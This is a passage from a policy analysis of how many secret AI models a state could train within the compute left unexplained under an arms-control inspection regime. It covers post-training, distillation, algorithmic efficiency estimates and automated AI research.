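| Second model branched from a declared run | No | If it ends up far enough ahead | If the previous model did enough of the research |

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), until recently most language models used about 100 times more computation for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much heavier post-training worthwhile, mainly by teaching models to reason through problems. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that models trained this way can reach a given level of performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with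 $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind.

That is why GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks after a smaller final run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because applying them to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it could spare.

A state that already has a declared base model (one that has finished pre-training) would have to hide only the post-training. Developers rarely publish how much computation that takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 405B on worked examples took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of its pre-training. It puts post-training at about 20 per cent of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

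The 2026 evidence on reinforcement learning's share of computation comes mostly from small models and theory. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent to 28 per cent as models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights. It may not keep rising, because in the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), reinforcement learning's share rises and then falls as the budget grows, and pre-training always gets the largest share. The one report of a much higher share in a commercial product comes from a company blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). It says that Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed using more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training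 the base model.

In the running example, one generation takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If reinforcement learning makes up 20 to 28 per cent of that, the state would have to hide between 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The unexplained remainder, R, is about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so N would be between 1.1 and 1.6. Even post-training that uses a fairly large amount of compute would fit within R, because the declared run already accounts for the earlier training.

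Training a model on a larger one's outputs, known as distillation, can take even less computation. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion weights whose score on a standard maths test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after training on high-quality synthetic data (data generated by other models). This took about 2 per cent of the original training computation. They would generally leave the computation used to produce such data out of a model's total, since developers can reuse the data for other models. However, the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things that make a model more capable.

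The inspecting state cares about how much of the work the other state has to hide, and producing the data takes so little compute that it hardly shows. Anthropic has said that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If each answer were 1,000 tokens long and came from a model with 400 billion weights, generating all of them would take about 10^22 FLOP, or less than a ten-thousandth of R. A state could declare that computation as ordinary inference. It could also collect the answers from a foreign company's model, and then the work would never appear in its accounts.

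Continuous training removes the starting and finishing points that inspectors would use to count runs. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could move towards updating a model indefinitely, while computation builds up gradually. For the AI Act, they suggest that developers notify regulators when they commit to a training plan they expect to pass the compute limit within a set time. In an arms agreement, inspectors could test the declared model at every visit and record a new generation whenever it passes the agreed margin.

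The boundary between training stages may also disappear. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual sequence of stages with a method that mixes data from an earlier stage into reinforcement learning. The mixed method was more accurate at small and large budgets, while the usual sequence did well at some budgets in between. If developers adopt such methods, separate limits for pre-training and post-training will be harder to enforce.

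The state makes a branched model by copying a declared model partway through its training run and secretly training the copy further. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the computation for the shared base once, then adding what each branch used separately. By that rule, the secret branch adds only the computation used after the split. In the example, R is just enough to finish one copy made when the declared run is 69 per cent complete. If the state waits until the run is 90 per cent complete, R is enough to finish three copies.

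The copies might be almost identical to the declared model. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may prefer to oversee developers or whole "model families" in such cases. This would avoid counting trivial variants as generations, but a family could also include a secret branch much more capable than the declared model.

### From a third of a model to thousands

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues limits each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for other training runs. The lower limit is meant for existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many would be public. An agreement couldn't stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large modifications. Because both limits apply to individual runs, inspectors would also need a rule for when consecutive runs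 on the same weights count as one.

The amount of computation used in post-training can vary widely. Epoch AI assumes that post-training OpenAI's o-series, which includes o1 and o3, took between 1 and 30 per cent of the computation used for the base model. If the base was GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the post-training would have taken between 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The American research institute Ai2 trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, which Erben and colleagues estimate took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. This training raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

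| What counts as one generation | Computation needed | How many R allows |
|---|---|---|
| Full training run in the running example | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.31 |
| Modification using a third of that amount | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.93 |
| o-series post-training, highest estimate | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1's post-training, at 20% of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 190 |
| Llama 3 405B's training on worked examples | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 440 |
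| Post-training run at the draft agreement's limit | 10^23 FLOP | 1,550 |
| Tülu 405B's training on pairs of answers | 5 × 10^20 FLOP | 310,000 |

The same accounts therefore allow either less than a third of a model or hundreds of thousands, depending on the definition.

The larger numbers are counts of training runs, most of which would not be capability steps. A developer who post-trained the same base model 1,550 times would get many variants of similar ability. Erben and colleagues think post-training works only on a model that has had enough pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, too, larger models gradually become the better choice as the total budget grows.

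Developers may also have already made the improvements that take the least compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. It expected growth at the current rate to last not much more than another year, because tripling post-training would soon mean nearly tripling the whole training budget. To improve on a heavily post-trained model, a state might therefore need much more than 10^23 FLOP.

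Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at problems. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. In the example, the state has 108 million chip-hours to spare. These yield 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, but only a quarter of that at 10 per cent, which is enough for about 390 runs at the draft agreement's limit.

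That is still a lot of runs, and small runs also weaken the premise about hidden chips. A hundred H100s, few enough to hide in a shipping container, could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or in just under four months at 10 per cent.

The fourth premise is therefore fairly secure for from-scratch models of a stated size but weak for capability steps, which are closer to what an inspecting state fears. Inspectors can't test a model they haven't found, so they would have to estimate C from the declared ones. They could look through the training records for the smallest amount of computation that ever took a model past the agreed margin, and set C well below it. Even then, the inspected state might know a way to pass the margin with less computation than C.

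### Experiments and the final run

The costs so far cover only the run that produces the finished model. Developers use far more computation on the work that leads up to it, such as small-scale experiments and training models they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, made up of $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. The training figure comes from press reports. The press also reported $1 billion for research, with the cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI doubled that figure because it assumed the cost was spread over two years.

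Only 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion went on the final runs of released models, according to Denain and Wu. They found that the share was also low at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, which both published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent. These are the best figures available, but they cover 2024 and part of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The old shares may not apply to a budget of that size.

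If C included experiments in OpenAI's 2024 proportion, it would be about ten times higher, and N in the example would fall from 0.31 to 0.03. With MiniMax's proportion, N would be 0.07. Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not FLOP, and that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Spending may be the better measure here, because a state uses up its limited unexplained chip-hours even when chips are waiting for the next experiment.

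An inspecting state still shouldn't count on those experiments to keep N low. The other state could declare them as legitimate research or finish them before the agreement takes effect. It could also use the same findings for several secret models. A state that is behind may be able to skip many experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere. If so, lagging companies should spend a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and they draw no firm conclusion from only three companies.

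Rules written for domestic law differ on whether a model's total compute includes abandoned experiments. Erben and colleagues would leave them out, while Casper and colleagues would include them. Because the state wouldn't have to hide its experiments, inspectors should include only the final run in C. The compute used for experiments is a reason to expect fewer secret models than the bound allows, but it doesn't lower the bound.

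### How many models, and how long a chain

Even an accurate count of secret models doesn't show how far a state could have advanced. A state could train a hundred models side by side from the same base, and none would have helped to build another. Five models trained in succession, with each doing much of the research for the next, may be a greater concern because each can build on the improvements of the one before.

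A chain takes time as well as computation. If τ is the shortest time from the start of one training run until the finished model can help with the next, and T is the inspection interval, then

number of links completed in one interval ≤ T / τ + 1, rounded down.

The extra one allows for a run that began before the interval and finished during it.

Large training runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. If τ is 60 days, a state can complete at most two links in a 90-day interval and seven in a year. If τ is 120 days, it can complete at most one link in 90 days and four in a year. These limits assume that each new model starts helping as soon as its training ends. Any time spent on testing slows the chain.

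In the example, computation limits from-scratch models before time does. As calculated earlier, a state using only the unexplained five per cent would need more than nine months to finish one run. For post-training, time is the tighter limit. The state would have enough computation for 1,550 runs at the draft agreement's limit, but if each took two weeks, no chain could complete more than seven links in 90 days.

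Training runs have been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. On that trend the largest runs would last a full year by around 2029, with a 90 per cent range from 2026 to 2036, and Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely. If runs kept getting longer, a chain of models each trained from scratch would take longer to produce.

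Developers choose how long to train, so a state in a hurry could choose shorter training runs. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a rough research note published by Forethought in 2025, models a period in which AI systems do all AI research and progress keeps accelerating. Having to retrain every model from scratch made the whole process take about three times as long when the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long when it lasted 30 days.

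Training runs can also get shorter. In one version of the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, part of each software improvement goes toward making the next training run faster. If a better method halves the computation needed to train an AI model, a state can train two in the time it used to need for one, or finish one in half the time and start on its successor.

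## How algorithmic efficiency weakens the bound

The bound's fifth premise is that C, the least computation a new generation could need, falls no faster than inspectors assume. In the running example, a 69 per cent fall in C brings N to one. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given model to a third of its previous level each year, C falls that far in about 13 months. If they cut it to a sixtieth each year, C falls that far in about three and a half months. Researchers have published estimates at both rates, and some slower ones.

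### Cheaper old models and better new ones

On a chart with training computation on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, AI models trained with the same methods and data lie roughly on a rising line. Better methods shift this line. Researchers can measure the shift horizontally, as the reduction in computation needed to match an older model, or vertically, as the gain in capability from the same amount of computation.

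Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less computation seven years later, or about 1.7 times less each year. Such estimates depend on the performance target chosen, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. An easy target makes progress in methods look small, because early models could have reached it with a little more computation. Early models might never have reached a hard target, so better methods seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

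Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured in both directions. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Then they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability extra computation adds and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The same computation therefore produced a model about 0.3 units better each year, and the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

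The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. On these figures, better methods account for a little over half of that, and the rest would require computation to grow about 4.5-fold each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar figure, four- to fivefold annual growth in training computation. A state that stopped adding computation would therefore keep improving its models at roughly half the speed.

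In this formula, both distances come from the same change in b. In practice, distillation can make the computation needed to catch up fall much faster than the computation needed to move ahead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the computation. But distillation doesn't give a developer a better model than the best one it can learn from.

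Hernandez and Brown point to an effect in the other direction. Progress towards a new capability may often be faster than progress after someone first achieves it, because earlier methods might need an astronomical amount of computation to reach it. A measurement that begins with the first successful model leaves out this earlier progress.

### Which kind of gain lowers C

If an agreement defines a from-scratch model by its training compute in FLOP, algorithmic efficiency doesn't lower C, so N stays at 0.31. But each model that the state could train in secret becomes more capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this about their own limit of 10^24 FLOP, and expect models trained at that limit when the agreement takes effect to be more capable, perhaps much more, than models trained with the same compute today.

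An agreement could instead count a from-scratch model only if it reaches a stated level of capability, such as that of the best model on the day of signing. C then falls at the catch-up rate, which includes the savings from distillation.

For a capability step, a new model has to beat the state's previous best, so the margin above that model matters. Suppose the margin is 0.56 units, the size of the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a state still using the methods behind its previous best would need about 28 times as much computation to train such a model from scratch. After a year of improvement in methods it would need 4.8 times as much, and after nearly two years a training run the size of the previous best's would be enough. If the previous best took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, N would start at about 0.01.

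That figure is reassuring only for training from scratch, since heavy post-training may pass the same margin with much less compute. It also applies only if the state has no better model to learn from. A state that is behind can distil from a foreign model already past the margin, though this step forward would only be catching up.

Producing an assisted successor takes computation both to run the old model and to train the new one, and these two requirements fall at different rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against conflating them. It lists three estimates that the required computation halves every six to eight months, and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Two of them concern training, while the third concerns inference and mostly reflects distillation.

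In the running example, the bound is the number of times the state could repeat the largest known training run. As algorithms improve, the bound has to count the models of that capability the state could produce, so the catch-up rate applies.

### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

The historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three a year. Epoch AI gives the 95 per cent range as 1.5 to 64. Anson Ho, who co-wrote that study and the 2025 one and wrote Epoch AI's article, concedes that the 2024 study has a serious weakness, because its statistical model assumed that every developer had equally good methods on any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the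 growth rate as much as nine times slower.

The more recent estimate is a sixfold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1 to 50. Two of the Llama families imply gains of four and five times per year, but the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less. They also excluded distilled models, so even if the sixfold estimate is accurate, it would be too low for a state that can distil.

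The fastest serious estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a trend to the models that reached each capability level with the least computation at each date. In comments on the forum copy, the author answered the objection that a few unusual models drive the result by pointing to capability levels that don't include those models, where the computation needed still falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year. According to Epoch AI, the author's overall guess is a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

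Lines like these often rest on only a few models. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year. That isn't credible, and Epoch AI isn't sure that the difference reflects better methods at all. Still, the example's C is Grok 4's computation, and if a fifth of it was enough a month later, N was already about 1.6.

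Ho's own best guess, in February 2026, was a factor of ten a year including post-training, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. He added that the answer might change from day to day. He contributed to all three estimates of 3, 6 and 10, so they are not independent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about four in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues still used three for a rough calculation in September 2026. They list the rate inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns, because outsiders are uncertain how much computation went into models released since 2024.

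Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the whole period, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Used together, they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, which is at the slow end of the estimates.

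Patel and Han's controlled experiment is stronger evidence than a trend line fitted to models whose training compute outsiders have estimated. But they tested only public methods, on fairly easy questions, without post-training or synthetic data. A state that wanted a secret model would also use post-training, synthetic data and any unpublished methods it had.

For an inspecting state that needs to know the least computation a generation could take, a factor of ten is a better central assumption for algorithmic efficiency gains than a factor of three. The lower figure describes pre-training up to 2023, before heavy post-training became worthwhile. A factor of 60 is a reasonable stress test for catching up with an existing model.

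### Gains that appear only in large runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), gives some reason to hope that C might fall more slowly. Earlier work implied that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

In one study, researchers started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones. Most of the modern parts improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. With all the tested improvements, the modern model was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

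The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Extending the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, gave a 352-fold saving from switching to transformers. A better balance between model size and training data (Chinchilla scaling) added a factor of 3.7. All the algorithmic improvements together gave a factor of 3,360, and these two changes made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total factor was only about 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

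The measured speed of progress depends on the model used for comparison. In one calculation, a series of ever larger modern models gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series shows no yearly gain, because its advantage stays at a factor of two. A fast historical rate may therefore come from using an old invention in ever larger runs, in which case it is weak evidence of how much further C will fall from today's methods.

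The experiments support this only weakly at the scale that matters here. Their largest transformer had 29 million weights, and the generation in the example uses about 40,000 times as much computation as even the 2023 level to which the trend was extrapolated. The experiments also did not cover post-training or directly test the effect of data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in how steeply performance improves with scale, and found almost none in its data. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the year before its article without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

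Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computation also gives direct evidence of progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this amounts to a twofold to fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, C should fall more slowly as it gets smaller, since each new secret run would be smaller than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's group for efficiency gains of 2.5 times a year in large pre-training runs and 1.5 times in small ones. A limit on computation might also slow the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that helps only in large runs may look unimpressive in a small test.

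Cunningham and colleagues show how strong this effect could be with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once the quality of the algorithms (A) exceeds the training computation (T), better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more computation. But researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because the industry was building large runs. A state that could hide only small runs would have good reason to look for methods that work in them.

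Better data may even help smaller training runs more than larger ones. Patel and Han think careful filtering could matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the measured progress to data, although he sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. If he is right, and if the filtering effect holds beyond small experiments, scale dependence gives the inspecting state less protection than Gundlach's results suggest.

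### The bound with a falling C

Suppose C starts at C₀ and falls at a steady rate g, so that after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−gt)

If C falls by a factor of three each year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. Let r be the unexplained computation per year. In a short time dt, the state can do r × dt of secret work, which is a fraction r × dt / C(t) of a generation. Adding up these fractions over an interval of T years gives

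N = (r / C₀) × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

If hidden chips exist, r also includes their computation. The formula slightly favours the inspected state because it assumes that an unfinished run benefits immediately from every new method. A real run mostly uses the methods available when it started, so the true number of finished models can't be higher than the formula gives.

In the example, the state has enough spare compute each quarter for 0.31 of a generation at the original compute requirement, so r / C₀ is about 1.24 a year. All the results below are calculated from that figure and are not forecasts.

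| Yearly fall in C | Source of the rate | N in the first quarter | N in a quarter starting a year later | Total for the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original example | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 1.57 times | Small experiments with public methods | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| 2.1 times | Scaling experiments extended to 2023 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 0.36 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
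| 6 times | Combined benchmark scores | 0.39 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | Best guess including post-training | 0.42 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 60 times | Fastest catch-up estimate | 0.54 | 33 | 18 |

In the first quarter, the assumed rate of efficiency improvement hardly matters. Even at 60 times a year, N stays near a half, so an inspecting state could ignore efficiency without being badly wrong. A year later, the same five per cent remainder allows between half a generation and 33 generations, depending on the rate. Inspectors who kept using the original C would still report an N of 0.31.

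Each of the 33 models would be about as capable as the best one at the start, and none need be better than the others. Another model at the level of last year's best may not worry anyone if the declared models have improved in the meantime. But if the agreement froze capabilities at the start, the state would have enough computation to repeat the forbidden run many times, or to use all of it to train one much better model.

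A falling C affects hidden chips in the same way. At the start, a hidden site working alone needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents to produce one generation in a quarter. A year later it needs about 54,000 if C falls threefold, 27,000 if sixfold and 2,700 if sixtyfold. A site with 2,700 is well below the size at which satellites can reliably find a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". But they expect the monitoring of known chips to keep working as the threshold falls, because inspectors check each chip individually, though it would cost more. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the amount of monitored computation has to start large or keep growing.

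The formula assumes that g stays constant, but g may rise if AI systems take over more of the research. How often inspectors should visit would then depend on how quickly g rises.

### Methods that a rival keeps secret

All the published rates come from disclosed methods or from models that outsiders could test, but C depends on the best method the inspected state has, whether or not anyone else knows about it.

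The inspecting state could estimate the other country's efficiency from its own by requiring its developers to report how much computation they need to reach a given capability, including with unpublished methods. This is a sensible first estimate if the two countries' researchers are about equally good, but it needs a margin. The gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 suggests that the computation needed can differ by a factor of five between two companies in one country at almost the same time. Dividing C by five raises the example's N in the first quarter from 0.36 to 1.8, assuming C falls threefold each year. To keep N below one, inspectors would then have to leave less than 2.8 per cent of the computation unexplained.

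Even that margin could become too small. If the inspecting state's methods improve threefold a year and its rival's improve tenfold, the rival gains a 3.3-fold advantage in efficiency after one year and an 11-fold advantage after two. Developers have usually caught up with one another faster than that. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training computation. Epoch AI attributes this partly to fast general progress and perhaps to distillation. But o1 was a product that others could use and study, and rivals could learn much less from a model that a state keeps secret.

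A rival state's declared training runs provide evidence of how efficient its methods are. Inspectors know from the accounts how much computation a declared model took, and they can test what it can do, so they can place it on the capability chart without seeing its code or data. Several declared models in a row would show how quickly the state's methods are improving.

Ho and colleagues tried something similar with simulated test scores. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, or about one inspection interval. When there was no acceleration, it still reported one in 38 per cent of cases on average. A single state would probably declare far fewer models than the simulation included, so its inspectors would have less data.

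The inspected state can also make its methods look less efficient than they are by training its declared models with last year's methods and saving the new ones for secret work. If methods improve threefold a year, each declared run would then need three times as much computation for the same result. That would matter to a state that sells its models or has agreed to a limit on its chips. Such a state might instead hold back a single important method, which would add less computation to its declared runs.

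A state could exaggerate how much computation a declared run used. This would free chip time for secret work and make the state's methods look inefficient, leading inspectors to set C too high. Deliberately poor performance on capability tests would also lead them to set C too high. Inspectors can therefore use declared runs only to lower their value of C, not to raise it. If the inspectors' own developers need less computation than the rival's declared runs suggest, the inspectors should use the lower figure.

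Some secret methods are easier to develop unseen than others. If a method works only in very large runs, the state has to try it in one, and either the method shows up in a declared model's performance or the run uses up much of the unexplained remainder. A better way of filtering text may need only small tests, and the state can use the filtered text in both declared and secret runs. If much of recent progress does come from data, inspectors have little chance of seeing such improvements in the accounts.

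People may be the better source of information about secret methods. Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to check that researchers are obeying limits on AI research. If a researcher described a secret method, the inspecting state could also try it on a small model and measure how much compute it saves, although a method that works only at large scale might not look useful in that test.

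## How automated research changes the rate of efficiency gains

The formula for a falling C treated its rate, g, as constant. In practice g depends on how much research goes into better methods, and AI systems now do some of that research. This opens a gap in compute accounting even if every entry is true:

1. An AI system can do AI research through inference that the state openly declares.
2. Inspectors can confirm that the inference took place without learning its purpose.
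3. The research lowers C.
4. A state that declares all its computation can therefore still weaken the bound.

### Research that looks like any other inference

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using other software. It can read a training program, rewrite part of it, start a test and decide what to try next. The model produces everything it writes through inference. The test is a separate job, often a small training run, and needs its own entry in the compute accounts.

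The inference may take up very little of a state's computation. A chart in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $600 pays for 12.5 chips running all day. A thousand researchers spending that much would occupy 12,500 chips, or 1.25 per cent of the million in the running example. Four groups of that size would fit inside the unexplained five per cent, although a state has no reason to hide work it can declare.

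The second step follows from the privacy of the checks, which normally show inspectors only that the sampled answers came from the declared model. This privacy protects a patient asking about a diagnosis, but it also hides an agent looking for ways to train models with less compute, because both uses pass the check.

The third step needs a qualification, because research can reduce the compute needed for inference as well as training. More efficient training lowers C directly. More efficient inference can lower it indirectly, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers, who may find ways to train models with less compute. So the bound can weaken even when the first efficiency gains are only in inference.

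How much it weakens depends on how strongly g responds to the extra research.

### Returns to research effort

The best-developed case for acceleration comes from Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden at Forethought, who studied what happens once AI systems can do all AI research. Until now, a developer who wanted more research has had to hire people or buy chips. With full automation, halving the compute needed for inference doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Those researchers then look for further improvements, each harder to find than the last. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

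The central parameter, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each further doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, so it takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers doing the work. The second doubling therefore takes 4 × 1.41 / 2 = 2.8 months, and the third takes two months. If r is 1, every doubling takes four months. If r is 0.8, the second takes 4.8 months and the third 5.7, so progress gradually slows.

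Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), published in late October by the research organisation GovAI, gives the newest estimate. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Among the earlier results it lists, Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Houlden's central figure was 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers found 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

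These differences matter because small changes in r compound. If E is efficiency relative to its starting level and g₀ is the starting rate, then

g = g₀ × E^(1 − 1/r)

The table applies this to the running example. It assumes that C initially falls at a rate of tenfold a year, that AI systems do all the research from the first day using a fixed number of chips, that training and inference improve together, and that nothing else holds the research back.

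| Returns to research, r | Fall in C over the first year | N in the first quarter | N in a quarter starting a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (low end of Davidson and Houlden's range) | 2.7-fold | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| 0.83 (chess) | 6.6-fold | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| 1 (steady progress) | 10-fold | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 12-fold | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden) | 18-fold | 0.42 | 9.7 |
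| 1.89 (language models) | No finite answer after 11 months | 0.43 | No finite answer |

The formula stops being useful in the last row, because efficiency can't become infinite and some limit would apply first. In the first quarter, N hardly depends on r, so the danger, as with a steady g, is carrying an old value of C forward for a year.

Tadepalli adds a second condition that Forethought's starting assumption leaves out, which is that AI systems must take over new research tasks quickly enough. As long as people still have to do some tasks, those tasks limit overall progress, no matter how efficiently AI does the others. Tadepalli estimates the pace of automation from "time horizons", the length of task (measured in a skilled person's time) that a model completes half the time. These have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of tasks in the test set, Tadepalli calculates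 that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After Tadepalli subtracts the part of this progress due to larger training runs, the central estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold of one needed to meet the condition.

The test set consists of software and research tasks with measured completion times, and may not resemble research as a whole. A model that can finish long programming tasks may be unable to decide which research questions are worth asking.

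Bottlenecks of this kind may also be temporary. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5 per cent of research in other fields. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent this if AI systems took over tasks fast enough. Part of the acceleration came from a feedback loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. An agreement that capped chip numbers would weaken this loop but leave the purely software one in place.

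### When research has to wait for experiments

The strongest case against acceleration is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. A laboratory that doubles its AI researchers without buying more chips will still speed up its research if the new ones can design better experiments and learn more from small ones. But they will have to wait for chips if every promising idea eventually needs a large test.

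Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily researchers can replace experiments. When σ is above one, more researchers can largely make up for missing experiments. When it is below one, a fixed supply of chips eventually caps the rate of research, however many AI systems take part. At zero, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

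*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period. If the companies responded by shifting heavily from people to chips, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. The paper's estimate of σ from these data was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

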